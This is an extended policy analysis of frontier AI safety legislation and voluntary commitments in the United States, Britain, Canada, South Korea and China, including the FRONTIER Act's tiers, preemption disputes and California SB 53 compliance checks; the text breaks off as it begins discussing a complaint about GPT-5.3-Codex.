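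### The reporting duties of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 made parts of that summer's White House pledges compulsory. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. It required any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the government:

- what it was training or planned to train, and how it protected that work from attack
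- who held the model weights and how it secured them
- how the model performed in red-team tests

The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

The order required companies to report but not to meet any safety standard. A developer could disclose weak security or an alarming test result and still release the model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it.

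These reporting duties lapsed when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier, so companies knew the duties might not last. OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary testing agreements with the government survived. The two companies could still show officials their test results, but no federal rule required them to.

### Three attempts to stop the states

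In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Senators softened the ban by tying it to federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed removing the moratorium, later put forward a plan that included preemption, so the vote does not show that all 99 senators opposed it in every form. According to her office's summary, the plan would set up a system for developers and their employees to report critical safety incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. In return, it would displace state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The moratorium would have blocked state laws without offering any federal protection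 in exchange.

Republican leaders revived preemption that autumn and tried to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. They gave up in early December after members of both parties objected.

Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes its two main measures: the attorney general had to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and states with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement arguing that federal rules implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

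Colorado had replaced its act with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The lawsuits may have encouraged the change, but companies had fought the act for two years and the state had already postponed it once. Colorado's act dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring. The order did not stop Illinois from passing a frontier safety law in 2026, and California's stayed in force.

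In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to AP, its framework called for protecting children, keeping electricity costs down, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching people to use AI. That list does not include testing models for catastrophic risk, the subject the three states had legislated on.

### A voluntary review and a forced withdrawal

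Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 1, 2026, set up a voluntary government review of advanced models before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The White House put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating the risks, but OpenAI wanted a civilian body, CAISI, to do it, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

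Later that month the administration restricted Anthropic's most advanced models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the result "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". The group campaigns for regulation, but the description is fair because two companies needed the government's agreement before they could release a model, a few weeks after an order rejected licensing.

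Under a licensing statute, the companies would at least have known what they had to prove. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that White House officials first demanded a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. After two weeks of negotiation, the Commerce Department partly restored access to one model, Mythos 5.

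### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals for a federal law in June 2026. They agreed that outsiders should test the most capable models but disagreed on whether the government should be able to stop a release.

OpenAI's blueprint calls its approach "reverse federalism". The states wrote the first laws, and Congress would now adopt the requirements shared by the laws of California, New York and Illinois, including published frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It would add yearly audits for large developers, which only Illinois requires. Congress would then preempt state laws on the same risks.

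Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend protections, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

The deadline would keep an understaffed agency from holding up the whole industry. It would also let more models reach the public unevaluated if Congress gave CAISI less money. To reduce that risk, OpenAI asks for secure funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers before the evaluations become compulsory.

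Anthropic published its plan on June 10. It would let the government block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, with fines that are based on a company's worldwide revenue and rise for repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The plan covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. It applies only to developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development, Quartz (2026) reports. Anthropic (2026) says it is more confident in some parts of the plan than others.

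If a company's model can help a novice make a biological weapon and its filter will not be ready for 90 days, the company could still release the model under OpenAI's plan and publish CAISI's warning next to its own explanation, while officials could make it wait under Anthropic's plan.

The two companies also differ on state laws. Anthropic urged Congress not to block them without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards* (2026). OpenAI's plan also puts the federal framework first, but the federal duties it proposes are mostly ones that OpenAI must already meet in at least one state, so it would take on few new duties and gain protection from stricter state laws. Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge to pause because rivals might not stop. A government power to block releases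 could stop them all, which gave Anthropic its own reason to favour one.

### From the June draft to the July bill

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their draft of the Great American AI Act two days after OpenAI published its blueprint. Besides rules for frontier developers, the draft covered workforce training, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI.

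Trahan told reporters on June 9 that "something needs to happen this year" (Bloomberg Government, *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says*, 2026). A week later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, which they expected technology companies to use in court against a wide range of state laws. One signer was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose frontier AI bill had failed that year. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

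The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced part of it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it. They narrowed the preemption clause to three subjects but removed its three-year limit. They kept only the parts of the draft that concerned the Commerce Department. The new bill has no whistleblower protections and omits the $300 million that the draft had offered CAISI. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, instead of CAISI, would write the rules and license the verifiers.

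Several safety advocates who had criticised the draft praised the bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", in comments that Rep. Lori Trahan's office included in *What They're Saying*. He also thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift".

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of any lower tiers. It measures revenue and spending over the previous three years, including those of affiliated companies.

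| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a framework; hire a yearly auditor; register; report on risks from internal use every three months |
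| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its protections are good enough |

A company that spends heavily but has almost no revenue would stay in the lowest tier, because a developer must meet both financial thresholds to count as large. California's revenue threshold leaves the same gap. The federal bill would narrow it by requiring only $50 million in revenue over three years, while California requires more than $500 million in one year.

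The definition of an incident is much wider than California's. Developers would have to report unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control of a model even if nobody had been hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified as loss of control. As in the EU, the reporting period would start only when the developer had good reason to believe that an incident had occurred.

**Compliance audits.** Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor must describe any material departure from the framework and assess whether the managers responsible for it have real authority. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The White House accord of September 2026 does not appear to require this publication.

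A licensed verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. Its work would include models the company uses only internally. A very large developer would have 14 days to explain how it would correct any weakness, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge the answer. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to file another report within a week.

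The U.S. House of Representatives text would require developers to respond to a verifier's recommendations, but would not impose a general duty to carry them out. The Under Secretary would have to issue rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and the bill's effect would depend heavily on how strict those rules were. The government would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give verifiers a reason to be critical, but people harmed in a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

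**Emergency orders.** The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order before completing a full finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger was too close. Once the order was issued, the developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. The provisional order would expire on day 45, so if both sides used all their time, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order.

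Until the Secretary issued a final order, a court could review a provisional order only on a constitutional claim. A company could therefore lose up to 45 days of sales before it could bring an ordinary legal challenge. The order would also cover later models trained substantially on the banned model's outputs, but it would not apply to a third party who had already downloaded published weights.

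The act would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the act had been law in June 2026, Anthropic could have asked a court to set aside the restrictions on its models. Officials would probably have replied that they were enforcing export controls for other national security reasons, and Anthropic would have had to show that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of their motive.

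### Preemption before the federal system works

Once in effect, the act would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the act. Its text is less clear, because a court could read "new" to mean duties that a state creates after the federal act, in which case the three existing laws might survive.

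If the sponsors' reading is right, state duties could end before the federal ones begin. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits, raised this problem when it welcomed the bill. Suppose the July text became law on March 1, 2027:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | States lose the power to enforce their duties; reports on new models become a federal duty |
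| August 28, 2027 | Deadline for the federal incident-reporting system and the minimum rules for frameworks |
| March 1, 2028 | Large developers must have a framework and hire an auditor |
| A year after the first verifier with room for clients gets a licence | Very large developers must hire a verifier |

A company that lost control of a model in May 2027 might have nowhere to report the incident. California could not enforce its 15-day reporting deadline, and the federal reporting system might not exist yet. For a year, no government could use these laws to penalise a large developer for departing from its own framework. The gap would affect audits less, because Illinois does not require them until 2028 either. Verification could be delayed indefinitely if nobody qualified for a verifier's licence.

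The sponsors could fix this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty takes effect. Companies would then face several sets of rules for about a year, but the largest are already preparing to follow all three state laws.

A second gap, which would not close with time, is that the federal duties apply only to developers above 10^26 operations, while the preemption clause protects anyone who builds an AI model. If a smaller model proved dangerous, as California's working group had warned one might, a state could not require the model's developer to publish a safety framework or submit to an audit for catastrophic risk. The federal act would not impose these duties either, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover the developer.

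### The rewrite after the elections

The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee. In September, LegiScan still listed it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its supporters will have to introduce it again.

After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan began changing the bill. On November 19 she released an outline that included "floor preemption", under which the federal act would displace only state laws that protect the public less than it does. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not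 released the full text by the end of November.

Floor preemption would remove much of the danger of a gap, but someone would still have to decide which law is more protective. New York and the July bill both give developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. California also protects whistleblowers, which the July bill does not do. If a court compared whole laws, California's could be preempted because of its slower deadline or remain in force because of its whistleblower clause. The outcome would be easier to predict if courts compared the laws duty by duty, and Congress could write that test into the act.

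### Why Congress has not passed a law

The dispute over whether federal law should preempt state law best explains the results of these attempts. The moratorium and the defence-bill attempt failed because of it, and each later version of the Obernolte and Trahan proposal has left more room for state law.

| Proposal | State laws it would block | Federal duties in return |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws regulating AI, for ten years | None |
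| Draft of June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Frameworks, incident reports, outside checks |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on three subjects, with no time limit | Wider incident reports, stronger audits, emergency orders |
| Outline of November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the act | The above, plus duties on recursive self-improvement |

The sponsors need preemption to attract Republicans and industry, but the more of it they offer, the more Democrats and state lawmakers they lose. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, praised the July bill as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A federal floor that states could exceed would leave some of that patchwork in place.

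The patchwork of frontier safety laws is small, since only three states have them and those laws are similar. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate covers state AI laws in general and rests on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. As an example of the patchwork, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, cited online safety laws at a debate in December 2026, saying they require companies to verify ages but limit the data they can keep. But the July bill would leave laws protecting minors to the states.

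The panelists at that debate agreed more than the votes in Congress suggest. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia wanted states to keep control over child safety, deepfakes and fraud but thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, could accept a common national standard if it matched the strongest state protections. Fiefia also attacked a three-year ban on state laws, which was in the June draft but not the July bill. Opposition to the earlier, broader proposals may have made the narrower one harder to pass.

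Rivalry between committees has probably delayed legislation more than it has reduced support for it. The June draft covered so many subjects that several committees could claim part of it, which may be why its sponsors introduced the Commerce provisions separately. That bill still went to two committees. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries did not rule out a special panel on AI, but incoming committee chairs lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions. Senators had not decided by December whether to create a new committee either. A single committee could move faster, though it would still have to settle the dispute over preemption.

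Federal proposals also differ on who should judge whether a model is safe. In his June order, Trump chose the National Security Agency, which has classified knowledge of cyberattacks but cannot easily explain its findings in public. OpenAI prefers CAISI, whose leadership has been unstable. The FRONTIER Act would give most of the work to private verifiers paid by the companies. Blackburn's plan would send incident reports to Homeland Security, and the AI Kill Switch Act would let the same department order shutdowns. Lawmakers could divide these jobs between agencies, so this disagreement should be easier to resolve than the one over state law. Agreeing on who can stop a release will be harder, because Trump's order rejected licensing and OpenAI's plan leaves the final decision to the developer.

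The White House has openly opposed state AI rules. In a February 2026 letter, it told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which it called "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much as California does. It passed a House committee without a dissenting vote but died in the state Senate. The letter is weaker evidence of how Trump would treat a federal law, since he wants a national standard and the July bill would have provided one. A version that left stronger state laws in place would give him less of what he asked for.

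His position matters more after the elections, because a president can veto a bill that Democrats pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats will have at least 259 representatives and 56 senators, so they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, nevertheless told AP that she saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress", partly because states keep passing their own laws.

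## Voluntary codes in Britain, Canada, South Korea and China

The United States had company promises but no national law to back them. Britain, Canada, South Korea and China also obtained or encouraged safety promises from AI companies, and each then took a different approach.

| | Company promises | National law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Access for government testers, 2023; safety frameworks, 2024 | Bill on the most powerful models, promised in 2024 | No bill by the end of November 2026 |
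| Canada | Voluntary code, 2023 | AI and Data Act, introduced in 2022 | Bill died in January 2025 |
| South Korea | Safety frameworks, 2024 | AI Basic Act, passed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 |
| China | Safety commitments, 2024 | Rules on public AI services, in force since 2023 | Release checks are binding; most guidance on catastrophic risk is not |

### Britain's missing bill

After the Bletchley summit, Britain had a new institute to test AI models and promises from companies of access to unreleased ones. The Conservative government thought it was too early to legislate. Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill the following year would make the companies' testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence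 from ministers. This would have been the simplest form of codification, because the companies had already agreed to the testing and the government already employed the testers.

The government first had to consult on the bill, and the consultation was repeatedly delayed. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, thought a draft could appear by April or May 2026 if the consultation began in late October 2025, according to MLex's *UK businesses could see an AI bill by April 2026*. On November 17, a member of the House of Lords was still asking when the consultation would start (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness told a parliamentary committee that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected such a narrow bill to do little about systems such as ChatGPT.

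In 2026 ministers stopped promising a date for an AI bill. In January the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a written answer that the government does not speculate about bills for future sessions (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). When a peer asked about AI legislation in July, the minister replying pointed instead to a "regulation for growth Bill" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government's AI update of September 7 listed no bill on frontier models.

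Ministers and the press have given several reasons for the delay. British newspapers reported in 2025 that the government wanted to align with the Trump administration, and later that it preferred a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Ministers have argued that most AI should be regulated where people use it, by the regulators for medicine, finance and other sectors. That approach works for a faulty diagnostic tool, but it helps less with the general-purpose models that were the subject of the original promise, because they could assist an attacker in any sector.

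At Labour's 2026 conference, Narayan claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS whom Breese cites, thought the minister had overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. The argument also applies only to models trained in Britain, though a model trained in the United States can harm people in Britain just as easily. Getty Images dropped part of its copyright case against the developer Stability AI because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

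Pressure for a law grew that September. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented a bill on September 8 to ban the development of superintelligence. The government would not support the ban but was considering narrower national security measures, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Six days later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, called for an AI bill and a single regulator. The committee points out in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that developers deal with the AI Security Institute voluntarily, that the institute has no statutory power, and that no regulator can test a model before release or stop its release.

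The committee's bill would be much larger than the one Labour had promised. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* describes a law covering every sector, with heavier duties for riskier systems, bans on some uses and restrictions on developing very powerful models. It would also address discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge automated decisions. These are serious problems, but a bill that covers all of them gives more industries and departments a reason to object. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, had already told the committee that it did not consider the privacy problems insurmountable under existing law. A short bill giving the institute a right to test frontier models would be easier to pass, but it would not address most of the committee's concerns.

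In a letter to another committee on September 23, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was considering the "full range of potential interventions". On October 12 he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He also asked developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. This request, which was not legally binding, was close to what the Seoul signatories had promised two years earlier.

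Britain may get a narrower law through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and energy companies, as well as data centres and firms that manage other organisations' computers. They would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October the government began considering whether these rules should also cover serious AI incidents, near misses and the loss of control of AI systems. As it stands, the bill mainly regulates organisations that AI might attack, so a hospital would have to report a break-in by an AI agent, but the agent's developer might not have to report it to Britain.

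On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which systems might improve themselves without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists his proposals. He wanted other countries to agree that developers should report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risk, although no British statute requires developers to do either. He planned to pursue this agreement through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He also asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. The only bill named in the announcement is the cyber security bill, with an amendment committing the government to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services.

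### Whether voluntary access held back the law

The British government has more experience testing companies' models than almost any other government. This voluntary access may have reduced the demand for a law, because ministers can point to an institute that already examines the newest models when MPs ask for a bill. Ministers' answers in Parliament give this some support. When asked in May 2026 how the government was ensuring responsible development, Narayan listed the AI Security Institute first, followed by the growth of a private industry for checking AI systems and regulation at the point of use, according to Westminster Brief. The minister who answered the Lords in July also cited the institute.

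However, the same access once made a law look easier. In 2024, Kyle planned to put the existing agreements into statute and presented them as a foundation for the bill. The agreements were still in place when the bill disappeared, so the government's growing emphasis on economic growth and good relations with Washington explains the timing better.

Access could also have made a law riskier to propose, because a company or its home government can withdraw voluntary access. In 2026 the Trump administration blocked testers outside the United States from some frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. By October 12 the institute was testing again, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Cabinet Office credited work with developers and the American government for the new evaluations. A minister might well hesitate to threaten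 the same companies with fines after this, but none has publicly given that as a reason.

The episode can equally support the case for a statute, since the institute had no legal rights and so no remedy when its access stopped. But a British law would have solved only part of the problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not cancel an American order forbidding the developer to cooperate. Unable to obey both, the developer might withdraw the model from British customers.

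### How Canada's bill died

Canada did not open its own AI safety institute until November 2024, two months before its bill died, so fear of losing access does not explain what happened there.

The Canadian government introduced the AI and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also proposed to rewrite the country's privacy law. ChatGPT appeared five months later, and the bill had no specific rules for general-purpose models. In September 2023, while the bill was before a House of Commons committee, the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI. He meant it to cover the period until the act took effect.

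Companies that signed the code promised to assess foreseeable harms, attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and publish information about the systems' capabilities and limits. Developers of systems open to the public also promised outside audits before release, which is more than the Seoul signatories promised a year later. More than 40 organisations eventually signed, including the model developer Cohere, BlackBerry and the telephone company Telus. Most of them did not train frontier models. The code has no penalty for breaking it.

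The act would have set penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or C$10 million, whichever was higher, for breaches of its main duties. Those duties applied to "high-impact" systems, a term the government would define later. Critics objected that Parliament was voting on a law without knowing whom it covered. In late 2023 Champagne responded with long amendments that defined the categories and added duties for general-purpose models. The committee therefore had to study the bill while its sponsor was rewriting it, together with a privacy reform that raised separate disputes.

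The committee had not finished when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on January 6, 2025, and Parliament's session ended. Every unfinished government bill lapsed. The House could have voted to revive the bill in a new session, but an election that spring made that impossible.

Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, put economic benefits ahead of broad regulation. By the end of that year, the government had not introduced a replacement for the act. Canada still had general privacy and consumer protection laws, a safety institute with no power over companies, and the code, which was meant to apply only until a statute was in place. Parliament never rejected the bill, which failed because of delay. A shorter bill on AI alone, with its definitions settled at the start, would have had a better chance of passing before the government fell.

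### What South Korea put into law

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on December 26, 2024, eleven days before Canada's bill died. South Korea's political crisis was deeper than Canada's, since the Assembly had impeached the president less than two weeks earlier. The act still passed because legislators had already combined 19 bills into one text with support from both main parties. It took effect on January 22, 2026.

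Much of the act promotes the industry, for example by supporting data centres, training and research. This made it easier to accept than a bill with only restrictions. The act also requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and sets duties for systems used in sensitive areas such as health care and hiring.

One article of South Korea's AI law covers the most powerful models. The government's implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations used in training, the same figure as in California, and adds conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is. Much of what the article requires matches the commitments made at the Seoul summit, which South Korea co-hosted.

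| Seoul commitment | AI Basic Act |
|---|---|
| Assess risks throughout a model's life | Required |
| Reduce the risks | Required |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | No equivalent |
| Do not develop or deploy a model if its risk stays above the threshold | No equivalent |
| Publish a safety framework | No equivalent; the developer reports to the science ministry |

The act also requires these developers to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. Like the laws in California and New York, it leaves out the promise to hold back a dangerous model. A company whose model could help a novice make a biological weapon would have to assess and reduce that risk, and the ministry could order it to do so if it failed to. But the act does not specify how much risk is too much, so the ministry would have to decide.

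If a company skips the assessment, the ministry must first investigate and issue an order, and it can fine the company only if the company disobeys. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. That is about half a minute of revenue for a company with $20 billion in yearly turnover, while California's maximum is 26 minutes of revenue for the same company. The ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year, which rules out fines before late January 2027. For a large foreign developer, the order and the publicity around it would matter far more than the fine.

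The threshold probably also made the duty easy for South Korea to adopt. Korean developers have generally trained much smaller models than the leading American developers, so in the first years the article would mostly affect foreign companies. Samsung and Naver, which both signed at Seoul, may have little to do under it. The law does not require Samsung to publish the safety framework it promised there.

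### China's commitments and the rules around them

China had already made pre-release checks mandatory when its AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments. The Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require providers whose public-facing services could influence opinion or mobilise people to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Sixteen months later, in December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. A state-backed industry alliance organised the signing, so the companies were making these promises to a government that already controlled whether they could launch a product.

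Zhang and colleagues describe which official texts cover similar ground. Their account makes it possible to sort the main promises by legal force.

| Promise | Closest official text | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Assess safety before public release | Interim Measures (2023) | Binding |
| Test throughout a model's life, including by attacking it | National standard GB/T 45654 (2025) | Recommended |
| Find and fix security flaws quickly | Emergency response guidelines (2025) | Guidance |
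| Prevent misuse in "frontier fields", added in July 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, updated 2025) | Guidance |

The Chinese standard is only recommended, but it gives specific criteria for the assessment that the Interim Measures require, so a company that wants approval has a strong reason to follow it. In October 2025 China also added binding but general language on AI risk monitoring and assessment to its Cybersecurity Law.

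The more important gap is in the dangers these texts cover. To pass the compulsory assessment, a provider must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. The standard lists 31 risks in areas such as content, commercial fairness and reliability. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems and leave catastrophic risk largely to guidance. The governance framework names weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it is voluntary. A model could therefore fail its assessment because of its political answers, but no equally specific rule requires a test of whether it helps a novice make a pathogen.

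In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary framework with two kinds of threshold. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs stronger protections and more oversight before work continues, and crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on development or release. One red line for biology is lowering the barriers to acquiring harmful agents. The two organisations intend other developers to copy the thresholds, which work much like those in Western companies' frameworks.

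Outsiders have little evidence of how far Chinese companies go beyond the compulsory checks. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability, but it has not published the results. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make every frontier developer keep a safety framework. The tests would let officials check companies' work on dangers that the companies have already promised to prevent. Chinese officials already review models before release and could add the tests to that review, so China would not need a new kind of regulator.

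## Checking whether the state laws changed what companies do

Outsiders can see little of how Chinese developers act on their safety promises. They should be able to see more in California, where Senate Bill 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework since January 1, 2026. California has the longest record to examine because New York's law takes effect a year later and Illinois did not pass its law until 2026.

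SB 53 passes the statute test, because its duties are in force and carry penalties. The conduct test takes six checks.

| Check | Where the evidence is | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company publish a framework? | Its website | Yes |
| Does the framework cover all ten required subjects? | The framework | Yes |
| Did the company follow it? | System cards, internal records, staff | Partly |
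| Did it report incidents? | Files of the Office of Emergency Services | No |
| Did the state act? | Court filings | Usually only once the state sues |
| Would the company have done the same without the law? | Its earlier conduct, and that of companies outside the law | Only by inference |

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thought in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge its effectiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Six months later, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports.

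### What the companies published

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) shortly before the law took effect. Anthropic says the FCF sets out tiers for judging how dangerous a model's capabilities are, and the protections that follow from those judgments. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. It also explains how the company guards model weights and responds to incidents.

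Those topics are about half of the ten subjects on California's list. Someone checking the framework would also look at how the company uses outside assessors, who is responsible for carrying out its procedures, and how it reviews protections before using a model extensively internally.

A requirement to cover a subject is easy to meet. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", so a developer might satisfy the item on outside assessors with one honest sentence admitting that it rarely used them.

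Anthropic keeps the FCF separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped the policy's general pledge to pause and removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of dangers. Neither change altered the FCF. If Anthropic also removed nuclear weapons from the FCF, it would have to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

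Because the two documents are separate, changes to the voluntary policy do not change Anthropic's legal duty. The separation also protects Anthropic, because the Attorney General can penalise it for departing from its legal framework but probably not for breaking a promise made only in the voluntary policy. However, SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them, so Anthropic could still break the law by claiming in its voluntary policy to run a test that it did not run.

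OpenAI, by contrast, appears to use one document, its Preparedness Framework, for both public commitments and legal compliance. Critics have treated the framework as legally binding, and in a dispute over one of its models, OpenAI argued about what the framework meant, not whether it was binding. Under this arrangement, an ambitious sentence written for the public can become a legal duty. That makes it easier to hold the company to its commitments, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer softer wording, such as xAI's reference to measures it "may utilize".

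### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating it. Nolan (2026) sets out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

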